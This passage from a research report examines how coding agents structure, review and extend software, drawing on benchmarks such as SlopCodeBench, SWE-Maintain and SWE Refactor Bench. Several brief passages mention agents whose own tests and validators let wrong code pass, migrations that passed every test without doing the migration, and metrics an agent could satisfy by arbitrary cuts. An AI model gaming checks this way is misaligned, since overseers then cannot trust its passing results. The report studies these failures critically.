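Sonwane and colleagues sorted the reviews into six categories, including design and architecture, which covers putting a change in the right layer and keeping responsibilities separate. In a sample of 100 Python reviews, the vast majority were about functional correctness, although many of the failed patches had made their change in the wrong layer. A model that isn't asked about structure may therefore comment mostly on behaviour, even when the structure is part of the problem. The tests don't check design, so a revision that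 fixed the bug but ignored an architectural comment would still pass.

More elaborate judges help in some cases. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), experts defined 11 dimensions of quality, with descriptions for scores of 0, 1 and 2 on each. Its judge agents can assess seven of them from the source code, but need to run the program or see its output for the other four. After the researchers refined the instructions, the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other on several dimensions, but not all. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared five judges that can use tools or work in several steps, and found uneven gains.

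### Training models to judge architecture

Reviewers can also shape a model before it writes any code for a user. In *Beyond Correctness*, Vasilevski, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a strong language model as two judges because expert labellers would be too expensive. The first judge estimated how much a task required understanding the codebase's architecture. The second checked whether a patch followed the project's own conventions, using criteria tied to its source code. The team then trained three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 3,360 selected examples.

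The trained models solved up to 27.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, an improvement of up to 540% over the untrained model and 256% over training on unfiltered examples. The second comparison is more informative because it suggests that selecting the examples mattered, not just the extra training. The percentage gains are large partly because the starting scores were low. If the best model improved by 540%, it started at about 4%. Agents running on much stronger models solve most of the issues in the same benchmark.

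The trained models also wrote patches with better architecture, and the gains carried over to other programming languages. But a model can learn the mistakes of the judge used to train it. If the judge accepts findOrders as a proper interface because it is in the right file, the model will learn to write more functions like it. Scores from the same kind of judge would then rise even if the design did not improve. A test on later changes to the code, made by developers who had no part in the training, would be more convincing than those scores.

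### Blind spots that the writer and reviewer share

A reviewer agent helps most when it makes different mistakes from the agent that wrote the code. Two instances of the same model learned from the same data, so they tend to overlook the same things. Starting the reviewer in a fresh session removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but doesn't change what the model tends to overlook.

In Song's results, one fresh review found 53% of the planted errors. If a second fresh review had been as likely to catch the errors the first one missed as any others, the two together would have found about 78%, but they found 62%. Most of the errors that the first review missed were evidently hard for the model to detect, so another instance seldom helped.

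Using a different model for the review should reduce the overlap. Song cites a comparison of five methods in which several models debate an answer, and only mixing different models consistently improved results. The comparison covered general reasoning, not code review. Different models also share a lot of training data, and agreement between them can mislead, as it sometimes did with SWE-Shield's judges.

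If nobody has told the writer or the reviewer that only the orders module may read its table, even a stronger reviewer may have to guess the rule from code that already breaks it. The reviewer needs the original request, the rules that a person approved and the reasons for them, and should not rely on the writer's summary of these. If the writer has noted that "notifications reads order data through findOrders, as required", a reviewer may accept that as part of the specification.

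The same problem affects tests. In the forum post *Coding behavioral anti-patterns observed from composer2.5 implementation work*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that the agent's code, tests and validators were all based on the same simplified assumptions, so wrong programs passed consistently. This is one person's experience, but the same thing could plausibly happen wherever one model writes both the program and the check. At least some of the expected results should come from another source, such as the owner's specification or an earlier version of the system.

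### Where people still have to review

A team also has to decide whether a reviewer's rejection blocks the change. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which may record a rejection while the change goes ahead, from a gate, which can stop it. Structural tests make good gates, but a model's opinion is safer as advice, given the false rejections that Jin and Chen found. One workable arrangement is to send a model's finding back to the writer only if it quotes both a rule and the line that breaks it, and to have a person settle any disagreement that remains between writer and reviewer.

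Before relying on the reviewer, the team should compare its judgments with those of people who know the system. The raw agreement rate can be misleading. Jarmak gives an example in which two graders agree on 90% of cases, but each passes 90% of everything, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Ordinary samples also contain few defects. If 2% of changes are defective, a sample of 100 will contain about two, and missing one halves the measured detection rate. The shop's owner would learn more by testing the reviewer on a mix of sound changes and known violations, such as the direct query, findOrders and a copied address table.

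Some standards never reach the model. According to studies that Ghimire and Damian cite, projects often merge agents' proposed changes, but people have to fix them first, often to meet project-specific standards. A person who makes such a fix can add the reason to the instruction file or the checklist so that the next review covers it.

Other judgements depend on facts outside the repository. For example, whether the shop should run a message queue depends on who will look after it at night, and whether payments and orders should remain separate depends on how the business expects to grow. A model can list the consequences of each choice, but the owner has to accept them. Jarmak notes that large organisations were short of reviewers even before agents began producing changes. The shop should therefore save its owner's time for these decisions and for changes to the interfaces between modules.

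## What happens when an agent keeps extending its own code

Most of the experiments so far end after one build or one change. The shop's owner, however, will follow the refund email with requests for text messages, partial refunds and the rule about gifts. Each request starts a new session in which the agent builds on what earlier sessions left behind. If agents make poor design choices, those choices should start to cause problems at this stage.

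### Thirty-six programs that keep growing

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation with 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At a problem's first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and the folder as it left it, but no record of its earlier reasoning.

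One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to search Python files, for exact text or simple patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches that match the structure of the code instead of its text, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. If an agent writes Python-specific logic into the core of the first version, it will have to rewrite that logic at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. It can avoid these rewrites by giving each language its own small component behind a shared interface.

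The specifications describe only what the program must do when somebody runs it or sends it a request. They don't name any functions or modules, and the agent never sees the tests, because either could suggest a design. The agent therefore has far more control over the structure than in the experiment by Patel and colleagues, which fixed the function names in advance.

Hidden tests check the new features, error handling and everything that earlier checkpoints required. A checkpoint counts as solved only if every test passes, so if the agent never repairs an early mistake, it fails all the later checkpoints of that problem. Orlanski and colleagues also dropped any problem that a strong agent could solve in one attempt, which partly explains low scores.

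### A formula for erosion

Agents that extend a program tend to patch new logic into functions that already exist. Over time, a few functions come to hold most of the decisions. Orlanski and colleagues call this structural erosion. Their formula gives each function a mass, based on its length and its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it). Erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

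```
mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

           mass of all functions with complexity above 10
erosion = ------------------------------------------------
                     mass of all functions
```

The square root keeps long but simple functions from dominating the score. A result of 0 means no function exceeds the threshold, and 1 means every function does.

Suppose the shop's notifications module has three functions, and sendMessage has gained a few branches with every request:

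| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| sendMessage | 15 | 100 | 15 × 10 = 150 |
| findRecipient | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| retryFailed | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |

Only sendMessage is above the threshold, so erosion is 150 out of 200, or 0.75. The agent then splits sendMessage into three functions, each with a complexity of 6 and 36 lines. Each has a mass of 36 and none exceeds the threshold, so erosion drops to 0.

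A score of 0 is fair if each new function handles one kind of message. But the score would be the same if the agent had cut the old function at lines 33 and 66 and passed a dozen variables between the pieces, which would be harder to follow than the original. The score also jumps at the threshold. If sendMessage had a complexity of 10, its mass of 100 would not count and erosion would be 0. One more "if" would raise its complexity to 11 and erosion to 110 out of 160, or 0.69.

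Erosion also doesn't measure which module owns what. The findOrders function that got around the shop's ownership rule in the previous section has only one execution path, so adding it would slightly lower the erosion score.

The benchmark's second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once.

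### What happened over the checkpoints

Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with a prompt that only asked them to solve the specification. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). It solved at least one checkpoint in half of the problems, but no model solved a whole problem. Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's funders, runs a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* that has since added newer models. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on it, with 32 checkpoints solved (16.3%).

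These scores understate how well the programs work. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover what the specification states outright, at 66.8% of checkpoints. Most failures therefore involved less obvious cases or damage to earlier features. But the share of checkpoints where agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Harder requests may explain part of that fall. Nobody tested this by giving the agents a clean program to extend for comparison.

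The structure got worse in most runs, with erosion rising in 77% of them and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, a tool for managing shared resources, Claude Opus 4.7 started with a main function that had 38 lines and a complexity of 13 and used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, which raised its mass from about 80 to about 1,425. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, in which seven options each had two almost identical branches, and never moved the repeated code into a shared function.

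Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits from each, to find out whether people's code decays in the same way. On average, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded as the human projects' code (0.68 against 0.34) and 2.3 times as verbose (0.44 against 0.19). Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects, close to what chance would produce. It rose by about 0.005 per sampled commit, compared with 0.026 per checkpoint for agents.

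The difference in level is probably real, since it appears whether the human projects are obscure or famous. The difference in speed is harder to interpret. An agent's checkpoint adds a whole feature to a program that is a few steps old, while a human commit may change a few lines in a years-old project, and the sampled commits can be anywhere from days to years apart. The two groups also built different things. Much of the benchmark consists of small command-line tools, which naturally put a lot of logic in one main function. A better comparison would give people the same 36 problems, one checkpoint at a time.

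People have maintained software with high erosion for a long time. SciPy and scikit-learn, two of the most widely used scientific libraries in Python, have erosion scores of 0.44 and 0.41. The human-written project that stands out most for verbosity is Hugging Face's transformers library, which scores 0.45 because it keeps a separate file for each model architecture.

### Asking for cleaner code

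The plain prompt does not encourage good structure, so Orlanski and colleagues also tested two prompts that do. The anti-slop prompt lists habits to avoid, including needless defensive checks, deep nesting, long if-else chains, trivial wrappers, and "god functions" that do everything. The plan-first prompt tells the agent to plan before coding, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct, and then refactor (restructure the code without changing its behaviour). It also includes most of the anti-slop list, so comparing the two prompts is not simply a test of planning against style rules.

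| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints solved (%) | Core tests passed (%) | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 11.2 | 60.7 | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2 | 57.1 | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2 | 62.2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 10.7 | 62.8 | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2 | 61.2 | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
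| | Plan-first | 9.7 | 63.3 | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 14.8 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2 | 63.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2 | 67.3 | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The summaries that accompany these results give different figures for the largest cut in erosion, a third in one and 62.3% in another. Based on the averages in the table, erosion fell by 34% to 57% with the anti-slop prompt and by 14% to 41% with plan-first. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average human project.

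The anti-slop prompt lowered erosion more for all three models, possibly because only that prompt includes the line "No god functions/classes", which directly addresses what the formula measures.

Both prompts had a drawback, at least for GPT-5.5, which solved 18 checkpoints with anti-slop and 16 with plan-first, down from 29. It is uncertain how much of this drop is real, because each figure comes from one run and solved checkpoints cluster within problems, so a few early mistakes can change the total a lot. However, five of the six comparisons went the same way and the sixth was a tie. One plausible cause is that both prompts advise against extra defensive checks. The hidden tests cover error handling, and an agent that tries to avoid unnecessary checks may leave out some necessary ones.

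Better prompts gave the agents a cleaner start, but the code then got worse in every case except GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, where it ended cleaner than it began. The anti-slop prompt may contribute to the decline, because from the second checkpoint on it includes an instruction to focus only on the new features. That can't be the whole explanation, since the code also got worse with the plan-first prompt, which includes instructions to refactor at every checkpoint. Neither prompt sets aside a session just for repairing old code, as OpenAI's team does with its scheduled clean-ups.

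### Whether worse structure makes the next change harder

The benchmark's own data hardly support the reason teams care about erosion, which is that they expect eroded code to be harder to change. A program's erosion had almost no correlation (−0.018) with the agent's pass rate at the next checkpoint, and a correlation of 0.167 with the cost of that checkpoint. The program's length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Orlanski and colleagues tried nine versions of the erosion formula, with different thresholds and weights for length, and the best reached a correlation of −0.136 with the pass rate. These correlations mix easy and hard problems, which could hide an effect or create one, so a controlled experiment would be more informative.

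One of the two experiments now available is CodeThread, by Patel and colleagues, in which an agent attempts the same issue starting from human code and from agent code that passes the same tests. GLM 4.7 dropped 13.1 points on agent code, the largest drop among 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The average drop was about 3.8 points, and in four combinations the agent did at least as well on agent code.

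The drop also varied with the kind of task, averaging 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring. One would expect this order if structure matters most when the task is to change it, although the refactoring figure comes from only 70 tasks.

As reported earlier, these losses had less to do with the complexity or length of the agent's first piece of code than with changes to how it checked inputs or handled errors. Suppose a human-written version of the shop's getContactEmail raises an error when an order doesn't exist, while the agent's version returns nothing. Both pass the tests, because no test covers a missing order. Later, someone adds a feature that retries failed emails when it catches this error. With the agent's version, the feature never retries, because no error is raised.

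Even this explains only part of the gap. In 20.6% of the cases it examined, a model judge traced the failing test to the changed behaviour, which had survived into the final code. Patel and colleagues could not isolate the cause in 74.4% of cases. Agents also lost more often when their follow-on change was longer than the one they made to human code, but that effect was barely significant.

### Features that never worked

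The second experiment, in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses a benchmark called SWE-Maintain. The benchmark consists of 100 sequences of three real changes, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. The agent makes the second and third changes twice, once on code where the project's developers made the earlier changes and once on code where the agent made them itself. The task, the agent and the hidden tests are the same both times.

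Pan and colleagues ran five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for a total of 1,996 pairs. In all ten combinations, agents working on their own earlier code solved the new task less often, by 5.6 points on average. The gap was 4.0 points on the second change and 7.2 on the third. On the first change, where both versions start from the same code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

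Pan and colleagues then sorted the pairs by whether the agent's own code failed a test from an earlier change before the new task began. In the table, a task counts as fully solved if the new tests and all earlier tests pass.

| State of the agent's own code | Pairs | Fully solved from developers' code (%) | Fully solved from agent's code (%) | Change in solving the new task alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
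| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7 | 1.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3 | 56.6 | −1.4 |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6 | 19.6 | −5.6 |

Almost all of the loss comes from the first row. Where the agent's earlier code passed its tests, the agent did about as well extending that code as extending the developers' code. After Pan and colleagues removed tasks that the earlier code had already solved by accident, or that they could not check, the agent scored 2.7 points higher on its own code, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1.

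In one of their cases, a failure spread from one task to the next. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a helper that reads a list of code changes from text. Its helper dropped the line endings when splitting the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the same library accept text directly. The agent found its own helper, copied the faulty method and failed again. When it started from the developers' code instead, the same agent copied the developers' method and succeeded.

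Pan and colleagues describe these inherited failures as a kind of debt, but many are better described as features that never worked. In 28% of the cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the earlier task. In another 26%, the tests failed over missing names or mismatched inputs, and some of those tests required the exact names that the developers had chosen. The agents also couldn't see the earlier tests. In an ordinary repository, an agent can run the existing tests and find out that an earlier feature is broken, so the experiment probably exaggerates how long such failures would survive.

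The conclusion still fits other evidence. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models from eight providers on long sequences of changes, and they struggled most with regressions, where a later change breaks a feature that used to work.

### Reconciling the two experiments

The results of CodeThread and SWE-Maintain conflict less than they first appear to. Agent code that passes its tests was still a handicap in CodeThread, but not in SWE-Maintain. However, the SWE-Maintain interval that starts at −0.5 is for solving the new task and keeping all the old tests passing. For the new task alone, which is closer to what CodeThread measured, the difference was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. That interval includes a loss as large as CodeThread's average.

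The projects also differ. Half of those in SWE-Maintain have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and the typical change touches one file and 17 lines, so structure has little chance to matter. CodeThread's largest drop occurred on SWE-Bench Pro, where the changes span several files of professional software.

Both experiments suggest that lost behaviour is a bigger problem than untidy code. In SWE-Maintain a test detected the loss, but in CodeThread the agents often changed error handling in ways that no test covered. A team could therefore keep the tests from every earlier request and run all of them in the hook that fires before the agent may finish. Tests for invalid inputs are also worth adding, because the agents' code tended to differ from the developers' in handling them.

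Such tests would even help with the shop's shortcut. When the orders module moves contact details to a new table and removes the old column, the refund email test from six months earlier fails, and the agent has to repair the query before it can finish. If the old column stays, the test catches the problem only if it first corrects a customer's address. The tests don't reduce the work of making the change, but they make it much less likely that customers are the first to notice a problem with the refund emails.

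Pan and colleagues go further and advise teams to protect later maintenance by keeping tests passing, not by reviewing agent code for structural drift. Their evidence doesn't support skipping that review. Three small changes are too few for a poor division into modules to make later work much harder. Among the pairs where the agent's code had passed its earlier tests, the agent succeeded from the developers' code but failed from its own in only 36, so the study could easily miss a real effect of code structure. Pan and colleagues did find that when the agent's earlier change was less complex, the agent was more likely to succeed from its own code on a later task that it failed from the developers' code. But they calculated 24 such associations, so one or two would look significant by chance.

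One of their own examples also complicates the advice. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which lacks some names from Python 2. The developer had defined replacements once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for this change and the next one. Later code from the project's history used the shared definitions, which the agent's version lacked, so eight of ten tests failed on an unrelated task. The example is somewhat unfair to the agent, because developers had written the later code for a file that contained those definitions. But the choice between one shared definition and many local edits is a design decision, and two rounds of tests did not reveal the difference.

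### How to use an erosion score

No experiment has yet shown that high erosion makes an agent's next task harder. The skeletons that Golatkar and colleagues gave their agents reduced erosion, which therefore shows that the agents wrote smaller functions but not that the programs were easier to extend.

Erosion may matter more to people than to agents. An agent can read a 240-line main function in seconds, while a developer has to keep its 92 paths in mind or go through them one at a time. These studies didn't test this, because an agent did all the follow-on work. Another possibility is that erosion affects agents only in programs much larger than these.

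The score is most useful as a trend within one codebase. If erosion in the shop's notifications module climbs from 0.3 to 0.7 over a month, someone should look at the functions with the largest mass and decide whether they do too many things. The score would be a poor rule for a hook to enforce, because an agent that can't finish until it drops can simply cut the largest function wherever that brings the complexity of the pieces below 11. A reviewer who knows the system would still have to check the cuts.

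Similar scores can also come from different faults. Orlanski, who leads the benchmark, compared Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on an earlier version of it. Opus tended to copy and paste code, while Codex built too many layers of abstraction. Both wrote god functions. Their verbosity scores in the current version are almost the same, at 0.44 and 0.46, but their code would need quite different repairs.

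### Whether stronger models write better-structured code

The runs on Snorkel AI's leaderboard suggest that the problem isn't going away by itself as models improve, so a team can't count on waiting it out. This selection is from late November 2026 and uses the makers' own names for their effort settings, which control how long a model reasons.

| Model | Effort | Checkpoints solved (%) | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
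|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3 | 0.79 | 0.39 | $1.25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3 | 0.75 | 0.36 | $2.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8 | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3 | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3 | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8 | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
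| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3 | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

Newer models don't consistently produce less erosion. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, then rose to 0.75 or more for GPT-6 Sol. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7, then fell to 0.50 for Opus 5.5 at the highest effort setting. The effort setting mattered about as much as the model. In all three pairs in the table, the run with more reasoning had less erosion, but it cost two to four times as much and didn't consistently solve more checkpoints. The list did not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

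The verbosity results look more encouraging. GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting scored 0.16, below the average for the human projects. The newer runs may not be strictly comparable, because Snorkel AI lists 205 rules for wasteful code and the original paper had 137. But extra rules should raise the score, so the improvement is more likely to be real.

All of these runs seem to use the plain prompt, so they show what models do when nobody asks for good structure. Adding a short list of habits to avoid lowered GPT-5.5's erosion score from 0.49 to 0.21, below that of any newer model in the table. The leaderboard also contains unlabelled rows that match the prompt experiment, so some of its low scores may be due to the prompt rather than the model. GPT-5.4, for example, appears three times, and its low erosion score of 0.28 comes from the anti-slop prompt.

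Some researchers suspect that better models write code with worse structure. Ghimire and Damian cite *AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026), which found that more capable models tend to write more bloated and more coupled code, even when the code worked or the prompts were detailed. The study counted code smells, patterns that often signal a design problem, in two experiments.

The evidence for bloat is a count of overlong functions. Five models, all from 2025 or earlier, each attempted 90 programming contest problems. Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters wrote 11 overlong functions, the 30-billion version wrote 7, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 5, and Llama 3.3 wrote none. The human solutions, one per problem, contained 1 in total. The counts are small, and Zhu and colleagues point out a confounding factor. On problems that no model solved, the larger models attempted a full solution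 with many special cases, while the smaller ones wrote short programs that weren't close to correct, so a short function can mean that the model didn't attempt a full solution.

The evidence for the claim about coupling is even weaker. It comes from 20 programs, such as games and an online bookshop, that a team of agents built using a single model, so the experiment could not compare stronger and weaker models. Longer programs had more architectural smells, with a correlation of 0.94, but the researchers counted smells per program, and longer programs have more places for smells to occur. The correlation therefore doesn't show that quality per line declined.

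The prompts were also not a fair test of guidance. In the contest experiment, the more detailed prompt required the model to put its core logic inside one function, which encourages long functions. In the other experiment, the more detailed prompts asked for more features, while every version already asked for separate modules. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an explicit limit, such as no function longer than 20 lines, might work better. The anti-slop results support the idea that naming the unwanted pattern helps.

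Evidence from real projects is more reassuring, but it measures something different. Ghimire and Damian cite a study of Java projects by Larsen and Moghaddam, in which the number of architectural smells did not change after the projects began using coding agents. The agents' designs may have been no worse than the developers' own, or people may have caught the bad ones in review. The count doesn't show which explanation is right. The first would support reducing human review, and the second would support keeping it.

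## Design tasks that still resist guidance

Most of this guidance assumes that somebody knows what a good design looks like and can state it. On some tasks nobody can, and on others agents fail even when somebody can. Suppose the shop's owner wants to move customers' contact details out of the orders module and into a new customers module. The agent may lack information, such as the fact that the accounts department relies on the address a customer gave at the time of purchase. It may know everything it needs and still overlook some of the forty places that read an address. Or it may produce a design whose quality nobody can measure.

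Each of these problems has a different remedy. Missing information can be supplied through questions and documents. If the agent lacks ability, the remedy is better tools, smaller steps or a person who does the work. Where there is no way to measure the result, somebody still has to devise a test, and until then it is hard to tell a better prompt from a worse one.

### Restructuring code across many files

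Agents do fairly well at small refactorings. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 Codex scored 75% on an earlier benchmark where the typical refactoring touches a single file.

Agents do worse on larger changes. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 170 refactorings from real projects in seven programming languages that changed 11.5 files on average. Experts rewrote every task description to specify the whole change and removed tests that would reject a correct solution. The best result was 41.2%, from GPT-5.2 in the OpenHands scaffold, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 38.8%. Since the descriptions were complete, missing information explains few of the failures.

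The agents tended to stop too soon. About 90% of the developers' own changes touched 20 files or fewer, while about 90% of the changes by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 touched about 10 or fewer. The agents usually found and edited the central files but left some callers, configuration files or test data unchanged. In the shop, an agent like this would create the customers module and move the table, but not update the payments reports that still read the old table.

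Some of this is due to the scaffold. GPT-5.2 solved only 21.8% of the tasks in the simpler Mini-SWE-Agent, where it took 25 steps on average, compared with 115 in OpenHands. It probably stopped too early in the simpler scaffold, although Gemini 3 Pro did worse in OpenHands. A simple remedy is a hook that, before the agent can finish, runs a structural test listing every remaining use of the old location.

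Thillen and colleagues tested even larger refactorings and measured carrying out a change separately from choosing it. Their 100 tasks come from real projects and average 92 changed files. In one version, the agent gets a detailed description of the refactoring. In the other, it gets only an area to improve, described in 38 characters on average. A patch scores zero if it breaks the project's tests. Otherwise, its score is the share of about 80 rules it satisfies. Each rule describes an old pattern that should disappear or a new one that should appear. The table shows the average scores for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models.

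| What GPT-5.2 had to work with | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Detailed description | 69.6 |
| Area to improve | 7.9 |
| Area to improve, with a plan written first | 15.1 |
| Area to improve, with several plans and a judge that knew the answer picking one | 20.6 |

The other models scored 34.4% or less with the detailed description. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied about 70% of the rules, but more than half of their patches broke the tests, compared with about a quarter of GPT-5.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often ran search-and-replace commands across the whole repository, while GPT-5.2 made targeted edits, which cost more.

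Thillen and colleagues conclude that deciding what to refactor is a major bottleneck. But the drop from 69.6% to 7.9% overstates the agents' weakness because the score measures agreement with one developer's choice. An agent that found a different but equally good refactoring would get almost no credit, and nobody knows how a second human developer would score with the same 38 characters. Still, some failures were plainly bad choices. One agent focused on a typo in a class name, and another added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements. Writing a plan first nearly doubled GPT-5.2's score, which is a good reason to ask for one. Weaker models, however, made larger changes when they planned, and those changes broke the tests more often.

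In practice, the shop's owner should choose the refactoring and then let the agent carry it out. The starting code also matters, since the drop that Patel and colleagues measured on agent-written code was largest for refactoring tasks.

### Replacing a whole technology

The hardest tests ask an agent to move an entire project to a different language, framework, platform or build system. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, set 20 such migrations and allowed 6 to 30 hours for each. The agent could run the original program as often as it liked, so in principle it could look up every behaviour it had to preserve. Each result went through three stages:

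1. A model checked whether the new technology had really replaced the old one.
2. A fixed suite of tests, on average more than 6,000 per project, compared the new program with the original. One wrong answer was enough to fail.
3. Six other agents each had an hour to find an input on which the two programs behaved differently.

Hong and colleagues ran eight models at various effort settings and accepted 28 of 520 attempts. On 13 of the 20 migrations, no model succeeded. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 5 of 20 attempts accepted at its strongest setting. Of the failed attempts, 180 did not complete the migration, 252 completed it but failed at least one test, and 60 passed every test but were rejected because one of the six agents found a difference.

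Of the 340 attempts that completed the migration, 58% passed at least 99% of the tests, but only 26% passed them all. The remaining errors were small but real. Four models moved a web application to React and each failed only one test, the same one, because the home page's address had changed slightly, which broke existing bookmarks and shared links. This is a gap in ability, and the benchmark suggests a remedy. When the old program still runs, a team can have a second agent look for differences between the two versions and report each one to the agent writing the new version.

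The first stage is needed because passing tests doesn't show that a migration is complete. Thirty attempts passed the entire test suite without completing the migration. In a project that moved a text-processing library from C to Rust, five attempts copied the original's control flow statement by statement. They passed every test but kept the manual memory management that the migration was meant to eliminate. Two outside researchers agreed with the model's verdict on 140 of 156 attempts, and the model was stricter in most of the disagreements. Specific criteria probably helped, as in earlier tests of model judges.

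### Two successful refactorings

Single cases show that agents can sometimes manage very large changes. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026), an agent removed an invariant that much of a 717,000-line codebase relied on. It changed 189 files in three days at a cost of $2,430. The agent first wrote a specification and checked it against the code in 14 rounds. After making the change, it checked the code against the frozen specification for 17 more rounds, until it found nothing wrong in two consecutive rounds.

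Repeated audits are a sensible way to handle agents that stop too soon. However, no person reviewed the code and no existing tests covered the new behaviour. The main evidence of success is that the agent stopped finding faults in its own work, and it could have missed the same fault in every round.

*AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring* (2026) describes a smaller case in which an agent moved logic into separate layers while tests checked for changes in behaviour. Imports in the routing layer, the code that receives requests, fell by 57.5%. Moving logic out of a layer also moves its imports, so this drop alone doesn't show that the whole system became less coupled. Average complexity per function barely changed, from 2.24 to 2.13, and the code grew by 16%.

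Dividing the work among specialised agents is another common idea, but *RefactorPlatform* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and cites studies in which teams of agents did worse than a single agent and used more tokens.

### Choosing between designs under competing demands

The shop's customers module could stay inside the existing program or become a separate service with its own server. A separate service is easier to update on its own, but it costs more to run, adds a delay to every lookup and can be down when the payments module needs it. The right choice depends on the shop's traffic, budget and plans, which are not in the code.

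*From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures* (2026) compares models' designs with those of people. Software architects rated three designs for each of two systems, without knowing where each came from: an existing reference design, one from a model without worked examples, and one from a model that had seen examples. They scored correctness, completeness, modularity and plausibility from 1 to 5. The model with examples got the highest ratings overall. The reference designs did well on modularity but were less complete, and the model without examples tended to add unnecessary components and connections.

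This is a good result for the models, but it doesn't answer the shop's question, because the four criteria don't include cost, latency (the delay before a reply) or ease of change. The architects judged designs on paper, and completeness favours a design that includes more, but in practice somebody has to run and pay for each extra component.

The lack of measurement is widespread. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026) cites a literature review which found that research had largely neglected to evaluate qualities such as how easily a system can evolve, and that many studies had no baseline. *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (2026) adds that earlier evaluations were small and that models often gave no explicit evidence for their decisions. A useful experiment would give architects and models the same requirements, fixed budget and traffic forecast,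 build the designs, and then measure running costs, delays and the work needed for a later change.

Speed is easier to measure than most requirements, but agents still often fail to improve it. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng et al., 2026) asked agents to make working code faster without changing its behaviour, on 60 tasks ranging from single functions to whole repositories. A solution had to pass all the behaviour tests and run faster by more than the normal variation between runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 40.0% of its attempts, Claude Opus 5 in 34.4%, GPT-6 Astra in 30.6% and Claude Fable 5 in 26.1%.

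Agents preserved a program's behaviour more often than they made it faster. In 774 of the 1,080 attempts the program still worked, but 445 of those were not measurably faster, and 208 were slower than before. Agents often relied on their own rough timing tests, which misled them. When Wang and colleagues gave agents reliable timings over several rounds, the success rate rose from 16.0% to 40.0%. The starting rate is lower than any model's overall average, so this experiment probably used harder tasks, and the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

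A team can give an agent the same kind of feedback on running costs, for example by showing it the bill for a test deployment. Ease of change is the exception, because nobody can observe it until the software has to change.

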